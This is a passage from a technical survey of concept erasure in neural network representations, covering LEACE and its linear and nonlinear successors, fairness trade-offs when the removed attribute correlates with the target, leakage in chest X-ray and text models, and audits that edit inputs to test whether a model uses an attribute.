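Here n is the label, written as a number or a set of indicators, and Σ_NN is the covariance matrix of the labels. This is an ordinary least-squares regression of the vector on the nuisance. The fitted value for each example is its group's mean. The eraser subtracts that mean from the example, which leaves the residual, and then adds the overall mean. With two equally common groups, it adds δ/2 to every vector in group 0 and subtracts δ/2 from every vector in group 1.

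Because the edit depends on the label, it can add information about the label to the vector. Suppose that Z is a single number and the two groups are the same size. In group 0, Z is 0 or 1 with equal chance. In group 1, it is 0 a quarter of the time and 1 otherwise. The best guess of the group from Z is right 62.5 per cent of the time. The means are 0.5 and 0.75, so the eraser adds 0.125 in group 0 and subtracts 0.125 in group 1. The possible values are now 0.125 and 1.125 in group 0, and −0.125 and 0.875 in group 1. The means are now equal, but anyone who knows these four values can identify the group every time.

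In preliminary experiments, EleutherAI found that networks trained from scratch on such vectors often predicted the concept better than networks trained on the original vectors. If a network will be trained on the result, EleutherAI recommends ordinary LEACE, which computes its output from z alone and so cannot add information about the nuisance.

### Four points that LEACE leaves unchanged

Ordinary *LEACE* can nevertheless leave all of the nuisance information in place. Take four equally common points:

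- N = 1 at (1, 1) and (−1, −1)
- N = 0 at (1, −1) and (−1, 1)

Both groups have their mean at (0, 0), so Σ_ZN is zero, Q deletes nothing, and *LEACE* returns every point unchanged. But the coordinates still determine N, since their product is 1 when N = 1 and −1 when N = 0. A network with two hidden units can recover N, because max(0, z₁ + z₂) + max(0, −z₁ − z₂) equals 2 when N = 1 and 0 when N = 0.

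Even a linear classifier can predict N correctly at three of the four points, using the rule "predict N = 1 if z₁ + z₂ > 1". This is compatible with the theorem, which applies to convex losses such as cross-entropy, not to accuracy. If a linear model assigned confident probabilities according to this rule, its loss at (−1, −1) would be so large that its average loss would be no better than that of a constant guess. A linear probe's accuracy may therefore be above chance on vectors that are perfectly guarded in *LEACE*'s sense.

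### What later classifiers and layers can recover

A developer usually trains another model on the erased vectors, such as a classifier of professions, and hopes that its decisions will reveal nothing about gender. The model's raw scores are uncorrelated with gender, but its decisions may still be correlated with it, because choosing the class with the highest score is a nonlinear step.

For a linear classifier with two classes, Ravfogel and colleagues prove a guarantee under a stronger assumption than *LEACE*'s. They assume that almost no information about the nuisance is available to linear predictors that output one of two probabilities, depending on which side of a boundary the vector lies. The classifier's decision then also gives almost no information about the nuisance, because any predictor that uses only that decision is of this kind. They also prove a version for accuracy: if the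 two groups are equally common and no linear classifier predicts the group with accuracy more than ε above one half, the rate of positive decisions differs between the groups by at most 2ε.

The four points show why the stronger assumption matters. The linear classifier is right 75 per cent of the time, so ε is 0.25 and the rates may differ by up to 50 percentage points. They differ by that much here because the rule gives a positive decision to half of one group and none of the other.

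With more classes, the classifier's predictions can reveal N completely. Ravfogel and colleagues place one cluster of data in each quadrant, in the pattern of the four points, and build a four-class linear classifier with weights proportional to (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1). The predicted class identifies the quadrant, which determines N. This works whenever enough linear boundaries can divide the space into regions that each contain only one group.

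"Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications" tested whether classifiers still leak gender after RLACE is applied to BERT's vectors for Bias in Bios. Classifiers trained to distinguish two professions leaked little. But when a classifier was trained specifically so that its predicted labels would reveal gender, four to eight classes were enough to recover it perfectly. This doesn't show that a classifier trained to predict professions would leak as much. It does mean that the guarantee for binary decisions does not extend to the final layer of a language model, which has thousands of possible outputs.

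Later layers can also turn a nonlinear trace into a linear one. In the four-point example, a layer that computes the two hidden units above makes N linearly readable at its output. *LEACE* therefore proposes concept scrubbing, which erases the concept at the input to every layer. It starts with the first layer and fits each eraser to the vectors that the earlier edits produce, so the next eraser would delete the newly readable signal. But no linear eraser prevents a layer from using the product of its inputs internally, and *LEACE* leaves open whether networks trained under such constraints would learn to encode the concept nonlinearly.

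### How much information perfect erasure can keep

A nonlinear eraser would ideally produce a vector Z′ that is completely independent of the nuisance and keeps everything else in Z. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives an upper limit on what it can keep. If the eraser sees only Z, then

I(Z′; Z) = I(Z′; Z, N) = I(Z′; N) + I(Z′; Z | N)

The first step holds because N can affect Z′ only through Z. Perfect erasure makes I(Z′; N) zero, and the last term cannot exceed the entropy of Z within the groups, so

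I(Z′; Z) ≤ H(Z | N)

The eraser must therefore lose at least H(Z) − H(Z | N) = I(Z; N), the information that Z contained about the nuisance. The result assumes that Z and N each have finitely many possible values, that Z has more of them than N, and that no vector occurs in more than one group. The last assumption means that Z determines N exactly, so the minimum loss is the entropy of the nuisance, which is one bit for two equally common groups.

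An eraser reaches the limit if the original vector can be rebuilt from Z′ and the label N. With the four points, an eraser that keeps only the first coordinate reaches it. That coordinate has the same distribution in both groups, and together with N it determines the second coordinate. H(Z) is 2 bits, H(Z | N) is 1 bit, and the first coordinate keeps 1 bit.

With other data, an eraser that always gives the same output for the same vector cannot reach the limit. Suppose one group has two equally common vectors and the other has three. Each output then has a probability of 0, 1/2 or 1 in the first group and 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1 in the second. The groups share only the probabilities 0 and 1, so to make the distributions match, the eraser must send every vector to one point. This loses all the information, although the limit is 1.29 bits. An eraser that adds randomness could keep more. The limit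 also counts all information equally, so it does not indicate how much worse predictions of the target would be.

### Nonlinear erasers and the probes that test them

Linear erasure can handle the four points if we first add the product z₁z₂ to the vector as a third coordinate. Kernel erasers do the same with a very large set of nonlinear features. But *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) points out that this protects only against classifiers that are linear in those features. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can block every nonlinear classifier without damaging other information, unless we know in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, the nuisance could be encrypted in the vector.

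*Shielded Representations* (2023) uses a nonlinear classifier instead. Its method, IGBP, trains a neural probe and moves each vector along the probe's gradient to where the decision boundary would be if the probe were locally linear. It then repeats this with a new probe. With a linear probe, each step is the same projection as in INLP.

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) introduce LEOPARD in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*. It learns an orthogonal projection that makes the groups' whole distributions match, using a loss that measures the distance between them with Gaussian kernels. The developer chooses how many dimensions to keep. A linear projection can remove a nonlinear trace if it deletes enough dimensions, as it does when it keeps only one coordinate of the four points. They found that LEOPARD works less well when linear signals are strong, so their better version first applies an orthogonal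 form of *LEACE*.

They trained new neural probes from a standard software library and averaged the accuracy over five runs. The table shows results, in per cent, for the version that starts with *LEACE*. The tasks were to predict a person's profession and a tweet's sentiment. The tweets' race labels came from the dialect of the tweets.

| Data and nuisance | Dimensions kept | Guessing | Probe, before | Probe, after | Task, before | Task, after |
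|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors, gender | 125 | 50.0 | 100.0 | 51.8 | – | – |
| Biographies, gender | 150 | 53.5 | 99.4 | 55.9 | 80.0 | 65.5 |
| Biographies, gender | 50 | 53.5 | 99.4 | 54.1 | 80.0 | 54.1 |
| Tweets, race | 15 | 50.0 | 88.0 | 57.2 | 75.8 | 70.2 |

On the biographies, reducing gender prediction to close to chance lowers accuracy on professions by about a third. The ranking of methods also depends on the measure. With 50 dimensions, LEOPARD left gender less predictable than an earlier eraser called FaRM (54.1 against 58.8 per cent). But FaRM hid gender better when measured by minimum description length, because transmitting the gender labels with a probe took 236.9 kilobits from FaRM's vectors and 193.5 from LEOPARD's.

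**Obliviator**, by Akbari and colleagues, uses HSIC, the kernel measure of dependence, in two alternating steps. The first trains an encoder to lower the HSIC between its output and the nuisance while keeping the output's HSIC high with the original vectors and, if labels are available, with the target. The second solves an eigenvalue problem for new features that align with the useful variables and have no measured covariance with the nuisance. These features become the input to the next encoder.

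The audit is stricter than a single probe because it uses the highest accuracy reached by any of several kinds of nonlinear classifier. After erasure with Obliviator, that accuracy was close to chance for gender in the biographies and for race in two tweet tasks. With BERT's frozen vectors and no target labels, the best earlier methods left it 8 to 12 points above chance.

The loss of accuracy depended on the language model. With target labels, erasing gender from the vectors of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model reduced accuracy on professions only mildly, while erasing it from BERT's vectors reduced accuracy much more. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between erasing gender and predicting profession partly reflects how a particular model has mixed the two, and not necessarily a link between them in the world.

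*MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) is based on the idea that natural vectors fill only a small, curved part of the space, and that edits which leave this region damage other information. The method also follows the gradient of a neural probe, but keeps only the part that lies in directions in which nearby natural vectors vary. It limits each step to a fraction of the distance to those neighbours and periodically retrains the probe. The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies *LEACE* and deletes two directions in which the groups' covariances differ most.

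The main test combined 13 language models with three concepts: gender, sycophancy and safety. Each concept had a control variable that the eraser should preserve, such as profession when erasing gender. The methods were compared under limits on how far accuracy on the control could fall. A new probe with 128 hidden units then measured how much of the concept remained. The table shows the probe's average accuracy, in percentage points above always guessing the most common group. It also shows how many settings were at chance, out of those where the method stayed within the limit.

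| Method | Excess accuracy, 1-point limit | Excess accuracy, 3-point limit | At chance, 3-point limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LEACE* | 18.3 | 18.6 | 5 of 39 |
| INLP | 14.1 | 13.8 | 7 of 39 |
| IGBP | 9.5 | 9.4 | 4 of 38 |
| Obliviator | 4.3 | 4.0 | 13 of 39 |
| MANCE++ without the restriction to local directions | 5.7 | 9.8 | 11 of 30 |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 | 0.0 | 32 of 37 |

The comparison between the last two rows is good evidence that restricting the edits helps preserve other information. The figure of 0.0 is weaker evidence that the concept is gone, because the probe was small, it had only 7,200 training examples, and Avitan and colleagues chose the best step of each iterative method using the same test data on which they report it. They say that these are measurements with one fixed type of probe, not guarantees. The limits also explain why Obliviator looks worse here than in its own paper,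 where it could keep erasing until its probes reached chance. Even with a 5-point limit, Obliviator did not bring the gender probe down to chance on any of the 13 models, while MANCE++ did on 12.

A more recent method is designed to reach the limit H(Z | N). In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train an encoder to produce the erased vector and a decoder to rebuild the original from that vector and the nuisance label. The loss is the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the HSIC between the erased vector and the nuisance. If reconstruction is perfect and the erased vector is exactly independent of the nuisance, the erased vector keeps H(Z | N) of information about the original, the most that any perfect eraser can keep. They note that training on finite data may not achieve either condition. Their theory also assumes that the rest of the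 information in the original vector is independent of the nuisance, which is unlikely when the nuisance is gender and the vector also encodes profession.

The method preserved more information about professions than Obliviator did. When gender could be predicted from BERT's vectors about 56 per cent of the time, accuracy on professions was about 74 per cent, compared with 61 per cent for Obliviator with target labels and 56 per cent without them. On vectors from a LLaMA model, the method's accuracy on professions was about 81 per cent, but a probe could still predict gender about 63 per cent of the time.

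## When the nuisance is correlated with the target

Developers usually worry about a nuisance because it is correlated with the target in their data. He and colleagues tested concept erasure on 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. A collapsed lung, the condition that a chest tube treats, appears in 88 per cent of the images with a tube and 11 per cent of those without. Any feature that detects collapsed lungs therefore also predicts the tube, so removing everything that predicts the tube would remove those features too. A probe that seems to detect the tube may also be detecting only the collapsed lung.

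A common measure of a probe is AUROC, the probability that its score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Let π₁ and π₀ be the base rates, the shares of positive targets among cases with and without the nuisance. Someone who knew only the target could then predict the nuisance with

AUROC = ½ + ½|π₁ − π₀|

For the chest tubes, this is 0.886. A probe score of 0.85 is therefore not evidence of a shortcut, even though it is far above chance. A score above 0.886 shows that the representation contains more information about the tube than the diagnosis does, but a lower score does not rule this out.

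### What marginal independence costs

If Z is marginally independent of the nuisance, any classifier that reads only Z must label the same share r of each group as positive. Group n has a true share π_n of positives. Each mistake changes the number of positive labels by one, so the classifier must be wrong on at least |π_n − r| of the group. Adding the two groups gives

error₀ + error₁ ≥ |π₀ − r| + |π₁ − r| ≥ |π₀ − π₁|

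*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves that this bound holds for every method and any amount of data. With base rates of 30 and 10 per cent, the two groups' error rates must sum to at least 20 percentage points. If the classifier labels 30 per cent of each group positive, it can be perfect on the first group but must be wrong on at least 20 per cent of the second. If it labels 20 per cent of each group positive, it must be wrong on at least 10 per cent of each.

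Overall accuracy can hide these errors because it weights the groups by size, whereas the bound weights them equally. If the second group makes up 5 per cent of the data and has an error rate of 20 per cent, while the first group has no errors, the overall error rate is only 1 per cent. The bound also assumes that the recorded labels are correct. If the difference in base rates comes from biased labelling, some of the predictions counted as errors are actually correct.

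When removal is partial, the lower bound on the sum of the two groups' error rates falls by the remaining difference between their rates of positive predictions. Zhao and Gordon tested adversarial training on census records to predict high income, with gender as the nuisance. The base rates were 31.0 per cent for men and 11.3 per cent for women. Without debiasing, the rates of positive predictions differed by 18.9 points and the two groups' error rates summed to 27.5. An adversarial weight of 5 reduced the difference to 3.2 points and raised the sum to 29.5. A weight of 50 reduced the difference only to 2.8 points but raised the sum to 36.0. The bound at that setting is only 16.9, so most of the errors came from the difficulty of the task and from the training method.

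### What conditional independence allows and costs

Conditional independence avoids the bound, because a representation that contained only the true target would satisfy it and still let a classifier predict the target without error. A classifier that uses a conditionally independent representation has the same true-positive rate and the same false-positive rate in both groups, a condition called equalised odds. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) presents equalised odds and equal overall error rates as alternatives to requiring equal rates of positive predictions.

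When base rates differ, a representation cannot satisfy both kinds of independence and still be useful. Under conditional independence, the distribution of Z in group n is a mixture:

p(z | n) = π_n·p(z | Y = 1) + (1 − π_n)·p(z | Y = 0)

Marginal independence requires the two groups' mixtures to be equal. Subtracting one from the other gives

(π₁ − π₀)·[p(z | Y = 1) − p(z | Y = 0)] = 0

If the base rates differ, the bracket must be zero, and Z then contains no information about the target.

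If a disease becomes more common in one group but looks the same in those who have it, only π_n changes in the mixture. Conditional independence still holds after this change, but marginal independence generally does not.

One drawback of conditional independence is that the same prediction means different things in the two groups. Suppose a classifier detects 80 per cent of positives and wrongly flags 20 per cent of negatives in both groups. With base rates of 30 and 10 per cent, a positive prediction is right 63 per cent of the time in the first group and 31 per cent in the second. Parikh and colleagues describe another drawback. If patients with a disease tend to have more severe cases in one group, matching the groups' distributions forces the encoder to give the same vector to patients with different severities. A doctor using the vector would then need to know the patient's group to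 tell how ill the patient was.

### Testing both conditions on seven tasks

Parikh and colleagues compared the two conditions on five tabular datasets and two diagnoses from chest X-rays. The nuisance was sex, race or, for one dataset about towns, racial composition. They varied the base rates by removing positive examples from the group with fewer of them. The results below are for versions in which they removed half of these examples. In the Dutch census data, this left base rates of 20 per cent for women and 62 per cent for men.

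Their main method, fair normalising flows, estimates each group's distribution and transforms the data to make the distributions match, either overall or within each target class. For the X-rays, they also tried adversarial training and a penalty on the distance between the distributions. After training, they fitted new probes on separate data: a logistic regression, a set of decision trees and three neural networks. The table compares ordinary training with the strongest flow of each kind, averaged over three runs. The equalised-odds gap measures how much true-positive and false-positive rates differ between groups.

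| Task | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, marginal | AUROC, conditional | Gap, ordinary | Gap, marginal | Gap, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (Adult) | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Occupation (Dutch) | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Violent crime | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Credit default | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Reoffending | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
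| Fluid in the lungs | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

On the Dutch data, the marginal method worked as intended. The strongest probe's AUROC for predicting sex fell from 0.77 to 0.52, and the difference between the sexes in positive predictions fell from 30 percentage points to 1. But among people with the same kind of occupation, a probe could still predict sex with an AUROC of 0.79, slightly higher than the 0.77 after ordinary training. The conditional method reduced this within-occupation AUROC to 0.56. The overall AUROC was still 0.68, as expected when occupation predicts sex.

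The marginal method widened the equalised-odds gap on four of the seven tasks and narrowed it on the other three. On the X-rays, a moderate strength was best. For fluid in the lungs, the gap was 0.10 after ordinary training, 0.02 at a strength of 0.5 and 0.05 at 0.95. Presumably, ordinary training encoded more about sex than the diagnosis required, so removing some of that information helped, but higher strengths also began to remove the real difference in disease rates.

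The conditional results are less certain than the marginal ones. In the same paper's list of individual runs, the conditional method's gap is 0.06 to 0.07 on the Dutch data. On the income data it is 0.41 to 0.48, although the main results show 0.08. The list may describe a different configuration. The gaps also depend on the threshold for a positive prediction. With a threshold of 0.5, the marginal method's gap on the income data falls from 0.40 to 0.06, because the model then makes few positive predictions for either group.

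Parikh and colleagues also adjusted the output on the Dutch data without changing the representation. Giving men and women the same distribution of scores reduced AUROC to 0.81, a smaller drop than matching the whole representation caused, but the equalised-odds gap still rose to 0.26. They then matched only the average scores of men and women within each target class. This did not shrink the gap, because the distributions still had different shapes. An eraser that guarantees equal means within each class would therefore not guarantee equal error rates.

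A smaller exploratory comparison covered 51 configurations on the X-rays for fluid in the lungs, with one training run each and the natural base rates. The table shows the range of AUROCs across each method's settings.

| Method | Diagnosis | Strongest probe for sex |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.840 | 0.961 |
| *LEACE* | 0.836–0.838 | 0.962–0.963 |
| *LEACE* on random nonlinear features | 0.818–0.836 | 0.831–0.905 |
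| LEOPARD | 0.829–0.834 | 0.834–0.876 |
| Normalising flows | 0.771–0.838 | 0.561–0.854 |
| HSIC penalty | 0.774–0.818 | 0.521–0.619 |
| Obliviator | 0.749–0.759 | 0.500–0.514 |
| Releasing only a sex-blind score | 0.825–0.829 | 0.510–0.512 |

Most methods left sex easy to predict, and the representations from which it was hardest to predict also lost the most diagnostic accuracy. Releasing only a single score avoided most of this loss but did not change the encoder that produced the score. Each configuration was run only once, so small differences in the table mean little, and Parikh and colleagues warn against reading the table as a general ranking.

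Information about sex could also remain when the fairness gap was small. In separate runs with standard adversarial training, the equalised-odds gap for fluid in the lungs was 0.03, but a probe still predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.95.

### Passing a global test and leaking within each class

*LEACE* makes the average vector the same for every value of the nuisance, over all targets together. When nuisance and target are associated, this forces a difference within the target classes. The covariance between Z and N has two parts:

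Cov(Z, N) = average covariance within the target classes + covariance between the class averages

The between-class part of the covariance is not zero if the classes have different average vectors and the nuisance is more common in one of them. For the total covariance to be zero, the within-class part must cancel it, so Z must remain correlated with N within at least one class.

Suppose the target is positive in 80 per cent of cases with the nuisance and 20 per cent of cases without it. A linear score is 1 point higher for positive cases than for negative ones in each group. If nothing else differed, the average score would be 0.6 points higher in the group with the nuisance. To make the averages equal, the eraser has to lower every score in that group by 0.6 points relative to the other group. Among cases with the same target, those with the nuisance now score 0.6 points lower than those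 without it. The shift also makes the target harder to detect, because a positive case with the nuisance now scores only 0.4 points above a negative case without it.

He and colleagues found both effects in the chest X-rays. They applied *LEACE* to vectors from RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on X-rays, to hide the presence of a chest tube from people using the vectors to diagnose collapsed lungs. The erased vectors passed two common audits. A linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser, and the best attacker on new data scored 0.804, below the 0.886 achievable from the diagnosis alone. They then gave the attacker the diagnosis and measured only how well it detected the tube among images with the same diagnosis. It scored 0.771, compared with 0.870 before erasure, while a linear attacker scored 0.606.

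A linear classifier also became worse at diagnosing collapsed lungs. Its AUROC fell from 0.907 to 0.731, and 73 per cent of this loss came from comparisons between images with a tube and images without one. The AUROC of a small neural network fell only from 0.918 to 0.897, so *LEACE* had made much of the diagnostic information unavailable to linear classifiers without removing it.

Their remedy, task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), computes the covariance between the vector and the nuisance separately within each target class, then deletes the one or two whitened directions that these covariances span. Fitting the eraser requires labels for both the target and the nuisance, but the result is a single formula that applies to new vectors without labels. On the data used for fitting, every linear score of the erased vectors has the same average for both nuisance groups within each target class.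 The eraser may keep the association with the nuisance that passes through the target.

| Measure (AUROC) | Before erasure | *LEACE* | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, all images | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

TC-LEACE recovered about three quarters of the linear classifier's loss and leaked about as much within each diagnosis as *LEACE* did. An audit over all images would wrongly rank TC-LEACE as the leakier method, because it keeps what the diagnosis reveals about the tube. Neither eraser protects against nonlinear attackers, since 0.767 is still far above chance. The linear guarantee also held only approximately on new data, because each fit had only about 100 images with a tube and no collapsed lung. When the researchers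 fitted the erasers on the same vectors they released, a linear attacker scored 0.564 and 0.530 within the two diagnoses after *LEACE*, and 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE.

The leakage also occurred with face images. Across 85 pairs of facial attributes and four image encoders, attackers scored between 0.860 and 0.900 within target classes after *LEACE*. Across all pairs, TC-LEACE's advantage was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The advantage appeared mainly in the strongly associated pairs, and most pairs were only weakly associated.

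An eraser that is given the nuisance labels subtracts each group's mean, and this made the leakage worse. On the X-rays, a neural attacker scored 0.066 to 0.142 higher within diagnoses than it did on the original vectors. The groups differ partly because of disease, and the subtraction removes that part of the difference too, so it shifts patients with the same diagnosis apart according to whether they have a tube.

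Even a perfect nonlinear eraser would not solve the problem if it only made Z marginally independent of the nuisance. Suppose the target and the nuisance are independent coin tosses, and Z records only whether they match. Z is independent of the nuisance, but Z and the target together determine it.

### Erasers designed to preserve the target

Other erasers keep the global goal but try to protect the target. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, introduce SPLINCE, at first called SPLICE. It finds the smallest linear edit P that satisfies two conditions:

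PΣ_ZN = 0 and PΣ_ZY = Σ_ZY

*LEACE* satisfies the first condition. The second keeps the covariance between the vector and the target unchanged, and is possible as long as the two covariances do not point in the same direction.

For example, take two uncorrelated features with variance 1. Suppose their covariance with the nuisance points along (1, 0) and their covariance with the target points along (1, 1). LEACE turns (z₁, z₂) into (0, z₂), while SPLINCE turns it into (z₂, z₂). SPLINCE restores the first feature's covariance with the target by replacing that feature with a copy of the second, so its output contains the same information as LEACE's.

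Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters prove more generally that a linear classifier retrained without regularisation makes the same predictions after either eraser. SPLINCE can therefore help only when the classifier is regularised or stays frozen, as the final layer of a language model usually does. In one experiment, they tried to stop Llama models from using stereotypes about professions to choose between "he" and "she", while preserving the models' use of factual gender, such as that of "waitress". For Llama 2 7B, one unit of factual gender multiplied the odds of "he" by 15.7 originally, 12.1 after LEACE and 24.3 after SPLINCE. The corresponding factor for stereotypes fell from 3.6 to about 0.8 with both erasers. SPLINCE made the model rely on factual gender much more than before, so preserving a covariance did not preserve the model's behaviour. Applying SPLINCE in a model's middle layers also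 sometimes failed.

The conflict between global and within-class guardedness also applies to SPLINCE. Because SPLINCE keeps the linear signal about the target, it must leave the nuisance correlated with the vector within at least one target class, as He and colleagues point out.

Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, instead try to separate the target from the nuisance before erasing the nuisance. They measure how much erasure would reduce a probe's ability to predict the target, train a transformation of the vectors to lessen that reduction, and then apply an existing eraser. Accuracy on the worst-performing combination of target and nuisance rose by 21.9 points on average, at similar levels of leakage. This suggests that much of the accuracy lost to erasure in their tests was due to how the model had mixed the variables.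 No transformation can remove an association between the labels themselves, so the error-rate bound still applies to any representation that achieves marginal independence.

### Why a nuisance probe learns the target too

Another problem with erasing a probe's direction is that the probe may use the target's features, even when the nuisance has its own feature that predicts it perfectly. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) show this in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* for a maximum-margin classifier, which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. Unregularised logistic regression approaches the same boundary if it trains long enough on data it can separate perfectly.

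Suppose the first feature's sign gives the target and the second feature's sign gives the nuisance. The two signs agree in most of the data, where the points are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and disagree in the rest, where the points are (−1, 3) and (1, −3). A nuisance probe that uses only the second feature is always right, and its boundary is 1 unit from the nearest points. A probe that weights both features equally is also always right, but its boundary is 1.41 units from every point, so it is the maximum-margin probe.

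Projecting out that direction moves both common points to (0, 0) and the other two to (−2, 2) and (2, −2), so the common cases lose all information about the target. The rarer cases still reveal the nuisance, and a second round of projection would delete the only remaining direction. A target classifier that used only the first feature would have been perfect before the projection, but afterward it can no longer classify the common cases.

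Using group means instead of a probe does not avoid the mixing. If 90 per cent of the cases in each group are of the common kind, the group means are (0.8, 1.2) and (−0.8, −1.2), so they also differ in the target's feature.

To test this on real models, Kumar and colleagues trained target classifiers on examples that all had the same nuisance value, so the nuisance could not help predict the target. A good erasure method should not change such a classifier's predictions. They then froze the classifier and applied INLP, which repeatedly trains a probe and projects out its direction. On natural language inference, with negation words as the nuisance, the classifier's accuracy fell to chance in every version of the data where target and nuisance were correlated. On two Twitter tasks, it fell below 60 per cent.

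Stopping INLP early did not reliably help. In one artificial task, the target was whether a text contained a number word and the nuisance was the text's length. When the two labels agreed in 80 per cent of examples, the classifier's accuracy first dropped after seven rounds of INLP. By then, INLP had made the classifier depend on length, which it had previously ignored. Changing the length changed its predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

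Adversarial training has a similar weakness. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a frozen encoder followed by a trainable linear layer, a representation that still uses the nuisance can give the target classifier a larger margin than a clean one without making the adversary more accurate. Training may therefore result in a representation that uses the nuisance. In their experiments, adversarial training reduced reliance on negation words but did not eliminate it, and it made no significant difference on the Twitter tasks. The adversary's accuracy levelled off above chance, in line with the correlation between the target and nuisance labels. This would happen even if only the target's features remained.

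The proofs assume that the encoder stores target and nuisance in separate features. Real encoders may not do this, but the experiments do not depend on the assumption. The researchers recommend testing any removal method on a classifier known not to use the nuisance. They also suggest training on pairs of texts that differ only in the nuisance, which directly breaks its correlation with the target.

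## Interventions that test whether the nuisance is used

Most of the evidence so far comes from probes, which cannot show whether a model uses the nuisance. To find out, an auditor has to intervene and observe the output.

Encoders often keep nuisance information that their task doesn't require. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) trained networks to recognise an object's shape in two sets of artificial images. The irrelevant variable was the object's vertical position in the first set and its orientation in the second. They estimated the share of the uncertainty about this variable that the internal vector removed, beyond what other labelled properties of the image already revealed. For ordinary networks, the share was 11.3 per cent in the first set and 42.7 per cent in the second. These networks identified the shape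 with 100 per cent accuracy, so their decisions cannot have varied with the irrelevant variable.

Concept bottleneck models give each labelled property its own part of the vector and train that part to predict the property. This training does not stop the part from containing other information, and the two figures were still 7.4 and 20.6 per cent. Both fell to zero when Almudévar and colleagues penalised any information in each part that its property could not predict. Their encoder also adds noise, so the theorem that deterministic networks can keep all their information does not apply to it. With the weakest penalty, accuracy on shape was 92.7 per cent in the first set and 100 per cent in the second. The strongest penalty reduced it to about 25 and 30 per cent, because shape was not one of the labelled properties and the penalty removed it as well.

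A head can also respond to information that a probe misses. For example, a linear probe does not detect N on the four points that *LEACE* leaves unchanged, but a head that multiplies the two coordinates changes its output whenever N changes.

### Editing only the nuisance in the input

Accuracy on the target does not reveal use either. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, compares two scores for a target T and a nuisance N that are each 0 or 1:

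s₁ = T and s₂ = T + αN, with 0 < α < 1

If α is 0.6, negative cases have an s₂ of 0 or 0.6, and positive cases have 1 or 1.6. Every positive case outranks every negative one, so both scores have an AUROC of 1. But changing only the nuisance moves s₂ by 0.6, or 60 per cent of the gap between the classes, and does not move s₁.

An auditor can measure a model's dependence on the nuisance by editing the nuisance in real inputs. Comparing existing texts with and without the nuisance is not enough, because they may differ in other ways. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a test set in which negative responses also contain more typos. A reward model that penalises typos would then appear to penalise negative sentiment.

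Asking a language model to rewrite each response creates a similar problem, because the rewriter may correct typos while changing the sentiment. Reber and colleagues rewrote responses to reverse their sentiment, then rewrote them again to restore it. A reward model gave the results a visibly different distribution of scores from the originals. Their method therefore never compares a rewrite with an original:

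1. A language model rewrites the response so that the attribute changes.
2. It rewrites the result so that the attribute changes back.
3. The auditor subtracts the score of the version without the attribute from the score of the version with it, and averages these differences over many responses.

Suppose correcting typos adds 0.5 to a score, while sentiment has no effect. A negative response with typos scores 1. Its positive rewrite, which also corrects the typos, scores 1.5, so comparing the two gives an estimated sentiment effect of 0.5. A second rewrite makes the response negative again but leaves the typos corrected, so it also scores 1.5, and comparing the two rewrites gives an estimated effect of zero.

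Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average if the rewriter's unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and if their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of everything else. The first assumption is doubtful for length, because a rewriter may add facts when it lengthens a response and remove them when it shortens one. A reward for facts would then look like a reward for length.

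### How far equally accurate readouts differ

Klein used edits to compare linear readouts of two frozen language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The comparison included 70 standard readouts per model and setting, drawn from seven layers and three families of methods, including logistic regression. In the training data, target and nuisance agreed in 90 per cent of cases. The measure is the average change in score when only the nuisance changes, divided by the average gap between the target classes. A value of 1 means that editing the nuisance changes the score as much, on average, as changing the target class.

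Crowd workers had written the edits for the restaurant reviews, and a language model wrote the others. That model and a second one then judged each pair of texts without being told which was the original. Klein kept a pair only if both judges found no change in the target, no other major change in meaning and no loss of fluency. The nuisance also had to have changed, which Klein checked with a word list for the product reviews. Placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms, had a median effect of only 0.01 to 0.06.

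The table covers only readouts whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best, within a margin of 0.01.

| Target | Nuisance | Edits accepted | Effect of edit, Qwen | Effect of edit, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the service, restaurant reviews | Opinion of the food | 41% | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse, biographies | Gender | 93% | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Opinion, product reviews | Negation words | 58% | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |
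| Opinion, product reviews | First-person words | 68% | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |

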